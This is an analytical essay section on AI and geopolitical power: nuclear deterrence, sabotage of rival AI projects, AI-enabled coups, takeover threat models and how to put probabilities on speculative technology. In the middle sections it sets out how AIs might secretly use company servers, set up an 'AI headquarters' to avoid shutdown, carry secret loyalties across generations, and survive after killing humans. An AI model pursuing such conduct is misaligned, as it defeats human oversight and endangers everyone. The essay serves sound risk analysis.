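*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Govind Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case without assuming any unknown technology. Pimpale argues that a disarming attack has been physically possible but prohibitively expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to add more. If AI let one country make interceptors for $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce, even without better robots.

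Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cost reduction look optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and management, sales and legal work for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of what they spend now, mostly on making and launching rockets. To reach a tenfold reduction, the remaining costs would have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale expects some of this to come from cheaper components, whose prices also include a lot of engineering. But an army that orders tens of thousands of interceptors already spreads the design cost over many units, so free design would save it less on each one.

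Both sides agree that speed could change the answer. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened countries adapt. If the advantage comes faster than they adapt, there may be dangerous periods in which one side is vulnerable. Rivals would probably notice a huge building programme, such as a new missile shield, but they might miss software that gets much more out of intelligence their enemy already collects.

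Deterrence could also become more dangerous without failing. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably might erode a country's confidence that it could retaliate. A frightened government might build more warheads or let junior officers decide when to launch. Either step could protect its ability to retaliate but make an accidental war more likely.

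The argument that deterrence will survive is stronger for now, because an attacker has to succeed everywhere, while a defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive the attack. But this depends on defenders having time to respond, and neither Fearon nor Winter-Levy and Lalwani can guarantee that they would have it after a very rapid jump in AI capabilities.

### Race, sabotage or ride it out

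In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence first. His main example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give a similar advantage, and would probably be enough to destroy even a rival's nuclear deterrent.

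The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win battles very quickly, but poor evidence that it brings lasting power, because Saddam Hussein stayed in office for another 12 years. When the United States overthrew him in 2003, it faced years of insurgency. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the example can't support Aschenbrenner's claim about deterrence.

If governments believed that claim, they would have good reason to stop a rival before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to do so, and call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage might begin with secret interference in model training and, in the extreme, extend to attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues hope this threat will deter states from trying, as the threat of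 retaliation deters nuclear war. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and remaining competitive.

Saboteurs would only have to delay a leading project by longer than its lead to put it behind. If the leader is four months ahead, a five-month delay is enough. This makes sabotage most useful in a close race, when no single project is likely to dominate anyway. Against a lead of several years, one attack would achieve little, and Pimpale points out that it might come after the leader has already trained the AI that matters.

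Michael Mazarr of RAND rejects the whole approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither could be sure when the other had reached the point that justified an attack, so each would watch the other with growing paranoia. The first objection applies better to bombing than to covert sabotage, which might need only one well-placed flaw. The second is harder to answer, especially for exotic technology, because a government can count a rival's data centres but can't see what the AI inside them has discovered.

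A different objection, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is that governments may race whatever the risk if they believe the winner will control the world, because losing would seem worse than a shared catastrophe. This belief would weaken any form of deterrence, including the threat of sabotage.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive whatever happens, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. Their strategy would make American AI development harder to disrupt and create ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They model it on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. An attacker has less reason to strike if it expects its victim to survive and fight back.

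Mazarr's own alternative is similar, but adds formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI projects, and more intelligence gathering on rivals. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no country will have a single moment when it could subdue everyone else.

Resilience is a better first choice than sabotage, since it helps against accidents and terrorists as well as rival states, and it doesn't require anyone to start a war on uncertain evidence. But it requires time to adapt and some idea of what to prepare for. Replacement ciphers were ready when AI found flaws in the old ones, but nobody can prepare a specific defence against a weapon nobody has imagined. Spare equipment, dispersed forces and reliable communications would still help against many such weapons. If one project did gain decades of technology in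 a few weeks, neither strategy would offer much protection afterwards.

### States, companies and unreleased models

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement in December 2026 that they had found flaws in current cryptography while testing unreleased models. A company can therefore be ahead of its competitors and its own government without outsiders knowing by how much, and estimates based on its public products may be badly wrong.

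Keeping a model inside the company may prolong its lead, because competitors can't study its answers or train their own models on them, but it also delays the income that pays for the next model. Even a company with the world's best AI may be unable to use it to rule anyone, because its data centres stand on a state's territory and usually draw power from that state's grid. If the company began to build a weapon, the government could send inspectors, cut off the electricity or seize the models. To escape this, the company's leaders would have to move somewhere more accommodating or take control of the government, perhaps with AI systems secretly loyal to them.

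A state already has an army, factories and the legal power to take land and direct industry, but it may not have the AI models or the people who understand them. A government working with one or more companies is therefore the most likely holder of an exotic physical technology. Together they could build it much faster than a company alone, but the project would involve far more people, suppliers and construction sites, which would give spies more ways to learn about it.

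A nuclear power might find it hard to deter an AI acting for itself. Deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values, and the AI might not care about any country's cities. It would still need electricity and working computers, so a nuclear war could destroy it unless it had already built a power supply and factories that didn't depend on people. Its victims might also not know which data centres it was running in, or even that an AI had attacked them.

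Models are easier to steal than factories because they are files. *Situational Awareness* warned in 2024 that China could steal American companies' models and catch up at once. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers designed to protect models even from the most capable governments, with strict internal barriers and links that let data flow in only one direction. RAND thinks companies could build them now with proven technology. These data centers would make theft harder, but they wouldn't stop a rival from developing a similar model itself.

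Rivals may catch up quickly. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, told 80,000 Hours that if other countries kept freely available models about four months behind the leaders, the Americans would be "on a clock", because every dangerous capability they developed would be available to everyone four months later. If factories double once a year, a four-month lead gives the leader only about a quarter more machines. That might be long enough to exploit a broken cipher, but hardly long enough to design, test and mass-produce a new weapon.

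Using a technology also shows rivals that it works. Stalin knew about the American atomic bomb project from his spies, but the Soviet effort stayed small until Hiroshima. After AGI, a government that saw an unfamiliar weapon in action could set millions of AI researchers to work on it the same day, knowing that a solution existed. The weapon's holder would therefore do better to keep it secret until ready to use it decisively.

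## Whether arguments about AI risk need exotic technology

AI could bring somebody to power without giving them a better weapon. A president whose soldiers are obedient robots might need only the weapons the army already owns. Several well-known arguments about AI risk rely on advantages of this kind. To see how much these arguments depend on exotic technology, suppose that AI passes the human level and that robots and drones keep improving, but nobody builds a molecular assembler or makes a decisive discovery that no one foresaw.

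### Seizing a government

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and enough of them can bring him down by refusing to obey. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They have in mind AI that is better than top human experts at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and they identify three risk factors:

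- Loyal AI workforces: a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else.
- Secret loyalties: the head of an AI company could have its AI systems train their successors to serve him secretly. Each generation would pass this on to the next, until the army bought a version without knowing whom it served.
- Exclusive access: a few people could keep for themselves an AI far more capable than anyone else's.

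Only exclusive access has much to do with new weapons, and designing them is just one of the abilities it would provide.

Coup plotters may need only a small part of the army. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson drew on a theory from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. According to the theory, soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won, and might do this by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. Davidson thinks a tenth of a robot army would be enough if it secretly obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

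Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could give illegal orders to robots designed to obey him, the head of a company could use robots that are secretly loyal to him, or someone with much better hacking tools could take control of the robots. In these three cases the state has already bought the robots, so the plotters don't have to invent or build any. Only the fourth, secretly building a private arsenal, depends on making new weapons, such as a fleet of tiny drones from a company's robot factories. Other routes involve no military AI. A president with the best AI strategist might win elections by large margins, exploit legal loopholes and remove the checks on his power one at a time. Between 1950 and 2010, more than 200 coups succeeded without AI.

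Robots that can fully replace soldiers don't exist yet, so they are arguably an exotic technology. But armies have their own reasons to develop them, and the political routes to a coup would remain even if the robots never worked well. The danger of a coup therefore hardly depends on exotic technology. Davidson and his co-authors also suggest that a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually give its leaders control of the rest of the world. That is much more doubtful without exotic technology, because other countries would still have nuclear weapons.

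### Outnumbered by ordinary AIs

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. People who worry about AI takeover often imagine a superintelligence with astonishing inventions instead.

His argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing needed for training would be enough to run

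10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one. If each copy needed ten times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, there would still be 30 million at the start.

People could switch off the computers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". The AIs might persuade or pay people to rent property for them, make a deal with a government, or secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs. From there they could recruit more people, build robots and develop weapons until they were strong enough to win openly. He mentions drones and biological weapons, but his argument doesn't require nanotechnology.

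Karnofsky's argument does assume that the AIs would cooperate with one another against people, so that he can ask what would happen next. If different companies' AIs did cooperate, competition between the companies would offer little protection. But if many AIs stayed loyal, they could help to catch the others, and the number of copies would matter much less. Hundreds of millions of AI researchers would also need laboratories and factories before they could produce an army, so their numbers wouldn't remove the delays in developing physical technology.

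The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a more systematic case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that can plan, understand their own situation, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarises his main steps, he argues that it will become possible and affordable to build such systems, that some of them will seek power nobody meant them to have, and that they will together permanently disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith also argues that power-seeking will be hard to prevent and that people will use the systems anyway because they will be so useful.

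None of these steps refers to a particular technology. Carlsmith discusses eleven factors in how an AI might gain power, including hacking, money, human labour, social influence and control of automated factories. Developing new technology is only one of them, and he warns that it could take a lot of time, laboratories and workers. He doesn't assume a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a single AI that defeats all the others. He points out that no one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how people run it, and humans could end up in the same position among many competing AIs.

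Without exotic technology, people would have more chances to correct their mistakes. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs will steal money or seize infrastructure in increasingly serious incidents, and that people will contain each one and tighten the rules, but he doesn't count on it. A slow takeover could still succeed if people saw the danger but kept using the systems because they were profitable. Climate change is similarly still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s.

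### What an AI would need to survive without people

Ruling people would require very different capabilities from killing them all, because an AI that ruled people could keep them working in the power stations. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra introduced the idea of a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep running, repair itself and make more copies if every human died. AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone and survive, but she thinks they might take control earlier, while people still did important physical work for them.

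*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, describes how an AI might become self-sufficient with ordinary machines. The AI would take control of one country through a human figurehead, build a robot industry there, and attack everyone else with familiar kinds of weapons. Nanotechnology would make this easier by letting the AI prepare in secret, build quickly, do without human workers, strike everywhere at once and gain more computing power than chips can provide.

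The post allows about a year for building the robot industry and expects it to become comparable in size to the whole world economy. A year is far too short. Even a country that already produced a quarter of the world's output would have to double its industry twice to reach that size. At the rate Binder calculated for a fully automated economy using existing technology, that would take more than two years, and rivals could easily notice the growth.

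Causing human extinction would be difficult for an AI. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, reports that he and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but not nanotechnology. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But they could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases or from deliberate, extreme warming. They thought an AI would fail unless it had the goal of extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, people who would help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating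 after humans were gone.

Experts disagree widely about when AI could carry on without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debates this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20. He points out that robots still lack the dexterity of a human hand and the durability of a human body. He once wrote that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and six years later they worked but still weren't widespread. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI systems to acquire those workers' knowledge beforehand, because companies will profit from training them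 to do the work.

Cotra and Lee both take seriously a second route, in which very capable AI skips humanoid robots and develops tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee thinks this could take decades. Cotra finds it hard to give a very low probability to it happening quickly, so her forecast depends a little on exotic technology, though mainly on robots.

### The problem of supply chains

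Robots, chips and power stations need parts and materials from all over the world. In a forum debate about how quickly AI could take over, one commenter argued that this makes a sudden attack close to suicidal for an AI without nanotechnology. A war or a pandemic would stop the trade that keeps its computers running, and the electricity grid might fail within days. The AI would have to leave the economy intact until robots could run all of it, which would probably take years. In that time, people could catch it preparing, keep it confined to a company's servers, or offer it a deal. The commenter thought that much of the danger other people estimated depended on an unstated assumption that a superintelligence would find logistics easy.

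Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI could win even if nanotechnology were impossible. He thinks it could earn or steal huge sums and break into nearly every computer system within days or weeks. It could then hire, trick or threaten people to get them to stop rival AIs and spread new diseases. He also pointed out that Stalin became a dictator with ordinary human abilities, although other people could in principle have stopped him.

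To show that the AI wouldn't need the old economy afterwards, Byrnes imagined that everyone had died at once. One AI remains, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip with its own solar panel and controls two robots. The robots build more robots from scrap and collect chips and solar panels from empty houses, using each chip and panel to run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips for decades, so the AI has plenty of time to start making its own. It could use simple, slow manufacturing methods that no company would choose today, and make up for their slowness with enormous numbers of machines.

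The commenter accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild industry this way, though slowly and painfully. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be about two million after 20 years, well within the life of the panels. Byrnes has therefore shown that an AI could, in principle, survive without nanotechnology or human supply chains.

But his thought experiment starts after the hardest part. If 800,000 people survived, some could find the robots and smash them. The thought experiment also assumes robots good enough to repair each other, whereas Lee worries about machines that need a factory repair after a week. And it needs an AI that can run on very little hardware. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ calculations a second would allow this, since one Nvidia H100 chip can do about ten times as many, but today's leading models run on many chips at once. An AI that had to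 wait for better robots and more efficient software would give people the years the commenter hoped for.

The example of Stalin supports the commenter's argument more than Byrnes's. Stalin spent years making and breaking alliances, and he took over a state that already had an army, railways and factories. An AI that followed his example could do without exotic technology, but it would need people's cooperation for a long time.

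### What exotic technology would change

Self-copying machines would make a large difference even to threats that don't strictly need them. The table gives rough judgements, and the rows marked "yes" assume machines that work as well as their proponents hope.

| Threat | Exotic technology | Speed | Warning time | Human helpers | Could a small actor succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | No | Years to automate the army, days to seize power | Years, if people recognise the signs | Very few | Yes, from the top of a state or AI company |
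| | Yes | Months | Perhaps none | Very few | Yes, perhaps even from outside |
| Many AIs gradually take control | No | Years or decades | Years, with many smaller incidents | Millions at first | No |
| | Yes | Months | Little | Few | Yes, one group of AIs might be enough |
| An AI kills everyone and survives | No | Years or decades | Years | Millions, until robots replace them | Only if it first controls a country |
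| | Yes | Weeks | Perhaps none | A handful | Yes |

Byrnes thinks the attack in the last threat would come much earlier, and the slow rebuilding would follow it. He thinks people might have only weeks of warning even if the AI had no exotic technology.

The number of human helpers AIs need deserves more attention. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody could secretly force or bribe that many, but Cotra points out that relying on a few thousand coerced people or willing defectors would be much more realistic. Ordinary automation will reduce the number over time, and researchers could track it by working out which jobs in mines, power stations and chip factories still need a person. Lee doubts the number will fall to thousands soon, because so many of the remaining tasks are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the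 work, somebody has to be there. A molecular assembler that worked from local materials could bring the number close to zero at once, without the gradual automation that people might be watching.

Exotic technology would also make the attacker's starting position less important. Without it, a coup is mainly open to people who already run a government or a leading AI company, and an AI has to become useful to millions of people before it can threaten them. Exotic technology might let a few people, or a single AI in one data centre, pose the same threat. It therefore adds most to the danger from a lone AI and least to the danger of a coup by insiders, though how much risk it adds overall also depends on how likely the technology is to work.

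### Nanotechnology as an example

Many arguments about AI risk don't need nanotechnology, and the materials researcher who started the discussion in *For FAI* in 2013 thought it was a mistake to mention it at all. The researcher already believed that an AI smarter than people could take control by manipulating them, rigging elections and making allies. Adding nanotechnology made the story more vivid but less likely. If powerful AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving and nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of working, a story that needs both can't have more than a 10 per cent chance.

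Defenders answer that nanotechnology is only one of many things an AI might invent, so the calculation doesn't apply. A story that mentioned only drones might also lead readers to picture a war that people could win.

The critics are right, though, that such a story puts off sceptical readers. The materials researcher was nervous about showing this kind of writing to colleagues, and would have dismissed the whole field as science fiction if the leap from smart computers to nanobots had come too early. Vermeer's team began as sceptics and gave up their hypothesis after studying dangers they already took seriously. That is only one case, but it suggests that familiar examples can persuade people whom nanotechnology would put off.

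Nanotechnology is merely an example if the argument still works when another technology replaces it. Karnofsky's argument works just as well with drones, and Carlsmith's hardly changes whatever technology the AIs use. But in *AGI Ruin*, the AI prepares unseen, needs almost no human help and kills everyone at the same moment. If it had to use drones instead, it would need factories, suppliers and probably years of preparation, and people might find out in time to stop it.

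## Putting a number on speculative capability

Anyone who wants to include an exotic technology in a risk estimate has to put a number on each premise of the argument. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular machine is possible to build at all. If it is, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI develops it soon enough to matter. If AI does, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the first owner keeps it exclusive and gains lasting power from it. The chance of all three is

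0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03

or 3 per cent. These inputs are only illustrations, and the answer is very sensitive to them. A sceptic who preferred 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would get 0.2 per cent, while an enthusiast with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 27 per cent. Their answers differ by a factor of 135, although they never differ by more than a factor of six on any one premise. The calculation can't settle their argument, but it tells them which premises to argue about. For the second premise, the estimates of development time that Epoch AI has called for might eventually replace the guess.

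Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps holding. The 0.3 is the chance that AI builds the machine in time if the machine is possible. Lowering it because the machine may be impossible counts the same doubt twice.

Erik Jenner raised this problem in a comment on a forum post that multiplied together survey answers about AI risk. He thought that many people answer close to 50 per cent because anything else feels overconfident, and that many don't fully take the earlier steps as given. The result then depends on the format of the questionnaire. If somebody answers 50 per cent for each of seven steps that must all happen, the result is less than 1 per cent, but if they answer 50 per cent for each of seven independent routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough, it is more than 99 per cent.

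### Why a detailed story feels likely

People tend to make the opposite mistake when they hear a story. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one way the first could happen. But the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the first and 0.47 per cent for the second.

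This is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which people read about a rather boring man called Bill, and 87 per cent thought he was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. When another researcher later asked how many of 100 men like Bill would fit each description, only 22 per cent made the mistake. Marshall and Meins also found that asking adults to think aloud reduced their mistakes about people, but not about drawing poker chips from a bag, where they could have worked out the odds.

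The scenario in *AGI Ruin* involves a DNA order, a gullible helper, a crude nanofactory, a solar-powered swarm and a simultaneous attack. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the whole story would have about a 33 per cent chance.

Yudkowsky knows about this problem, and in *Conjunction Fallacy* he invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. His own scenario is only meant as an example, but a reader who found the general claim convincing because of the story still has to ask how likely the claim is without it. It might help to imagine 100 futures and ask in how many the claim comes true, as it did in the Bill example.

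### One technology out of many

People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. Suppose an AI might develop any of ten exotic technologies, each with the same 3 per cent chance of giving its owner lasting power. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26

Someone who examined the technologies one at a time and dismissed each as improbable would have overlooked a danger with a one-in-four chance.

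But they are unlikely to be independent, because they all need AI to speed up development. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it does so by enough, and that each technology then has a 10 per cent chance. If AI doesn't speed up development, none of them arrives in time. Each technology still has a 3 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now

0.3 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 0.195

or about 20 per cent. The difference grows with the length of the list.

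| Technologies on the list | If all are independent | If all need AI to speed up development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 26% | 20% |
| 20 | 46% | 26% |
| 50 | 78% | 30% |

With a shared premise, the total cannot exceed 30 per cent, however long the list. Evidence about the premise matters much more than adding another technology. If new results from automated laboratories raised the probability of the premise from 30 to 60 per cent, the figure for ten technologies would double to 39 per cent.

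The entries on a real list probably share several premises. Each of pimpale's eight routes to a decisive strategic advantage might be enough on its own, but a rival with equally good AI could defend itself better against nearly all of them. Suppose the ten technologies also need the leader to be well ahead of everyone else, which has a 50 per cent chance whether or not AI speeds up development. If each technology has a 20 per cent chance when both premises hold, its overall chance is still 3 per cent, but the chance of at least one falls to 13 per cent. Lists are therefore most persuasive when their entries could fail for different reasons, so a cyberweapon and a drone swarm make a better pair than two designs for a nanofactory.

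### What exotic technology adds

Even a technology that works may add little to the danger if its owner would have won without it. Suppose an AI tries to take control, and that hacking, money, persuasion and ordinary weapons would be enough in 60 per cent of cases. Exotic technology would be enough in 20 per cent. If the two are independent, the AI succeeds by one means or the other in

1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68

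or 68 per cent of cases. The marginal contribution of exotic technology, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist without it, is therefore 8 percentage points and not 20. In the other 12, the AI would have won anyway.

Assuming independence probably overstates exotic technology's contribution. An AI able to invent a nanofactory would presumably also be unusually good at hacking and persuasion, so the cases where exotic technology works would overlap more with those where ordinary means work. If ordinary means would also have worked in cases accounting for 18 of the 20 percentage points, exotic technology would add only two.

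Exotic technology adds almost the full 20 points where ordinary means seldom work. If ordinary means were enough in only 5 per cent of cases, it would add 19. An AI that wants to kill everyone and survive is closer to this situation, while insiders planning a coup are closer to the first case. The calculation also leaves out how long winning takes. If an AI would have won in ten years by ordinary means but wins in one with nanomachines, the probability is the same, but people have nine fewer years in which they might stop it.

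The contribution could be zero or negative, because defenders might use exotic technology too. If better defences cut the success rate of ordinary means from 60 to 50 per cent, and exotic weapons worked in 20 per cent of the cases where ordinary means failed, the total would be 60 per cent, the same as without exotic technology. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, which profiles the field under another name, reaches no firm view on whether developing it would be good or bad overall.

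### What experts have guessed

In July 2008, people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford guessed the chances of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, including these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
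| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The respondents thus considered nanotechnology weapons as likely as superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent.

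These numbers have some historical interest, but they are weak evidence. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes may worry about them more than other experts do. One talk covered the "looming impacts" of molecular manufacturing, which may have made that danger easier to imagine. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and they advised readers to treat the results with caution.

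The answers also seem inconsistent, because the median estimate of the chance of extinction was higher for nanotechnology weapons than for all wars combined. That could make sense if respondents expected terrorists or an AI to use the weapons, or if different people answered the two questions. But the conjunction fallacy could produce the same pattern, since a particular new weapon is easier to picture than war in general.

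In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years, counting permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He gave unforeseen risks from human activity a 1 in 30 chance of causing one, the same as engineered pandemics and about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war (1 in 1,000). He put unaligned AI at 1 in 10.

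Ord counts nanotechnology among the "other" human-made risks, to which he gave a combined 1 in 50. As MichaelA explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, this category also covers dystopias, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments, so Ord's figure for nanotechnology alone must be below 1 in 50.

Ord presented these numbers as personal judgements that could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen risks, that gives a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. MichaelA was surprised that Ord thought he could be even that precise, and suspected that such estimates might be wrong by more than a factor of ten. This seems especially reasonable for unforeseen risks, since nobody can check what belongs in the category. A commenter added that nobody can test the accuracy of Ord's estimates because they concern too few events, most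 of them unlikely and far in the future.

Neither set of numbers measures what exotic technology adds to the danger from AI. If a superintelligence killed everyone with nanomachines, the 2008 respondents might have counted it under AI, nanotechnology or both. Ord would presumably have counted it under AI. In *The Precipice Revisited*, an update almost four years after the book, he looked again at climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not at nanotechnology or unforeseen risks.

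Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant PhD, had spent the equivalent of about nine months on nanotechnology when he wrote *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. In it, he made a "wild guess" that advanced nanotechnology had a 1 to 2 per cent chance of arriving within a couple of decades if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole world, did not come first. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports another of his guesses, 4 to 5 per cent by 2040, apparently without that condition. Snodin called the second guess unstable.

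If the two guesses are compatible, AI accounts for most of the 4.5 per cent overall chance. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive early enough to help. Nanotechnology would then need a chance of about 12 per cent with such AI, compared with 1.5 per cent without it, and about three-quarters of the 4.5 per cent would come from futures with transformative AI. These are guesses about when the technology might arrive, so the chance of a catastrophe would be lower.

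Ranking dangers can make errors worse. Suppose an expert assesses ten dangers, each with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and is equally likely to estimate each one correctly, ten times too high or ten times too low. The danger at the top of the list then has a 98 per cent chance of being one the expert overestimated tenfold. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, is a good reason to be suspicious when a speculative technology ranks above a familiar one. But the same errors could place a serious danger near the bottom.

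More data would not solve the problem soon. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, too few to establish a good trend. Any trend would also describe today's AI, not the future systems that people fear. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. An estimate of 10 per cent over a few decades would make AI a top priority, so a badly founded number could have a lot of influence.

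*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against its launch in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is a choice, people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate enough to rank nanotechnology against engineered viruses. Giving a wide range and the reasons for it would be more honest than giving a single figure.

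### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every calculation of risk leaves out the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Ord had worked on this problem well before his book. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

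P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The reader's estimate should then be just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

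Such mistakes are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The flaw may be in the theory, in the model based on it or in the arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin's calculation from the Earth's heat put the planet's age at only 20 to 40 million years, because nobody knew about radioactivity. In 1954, American weapons designers understood the physics but left one of the reactions out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15.

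A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to notice if it hadn't. When they corrected for this, they got an even lower risk, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

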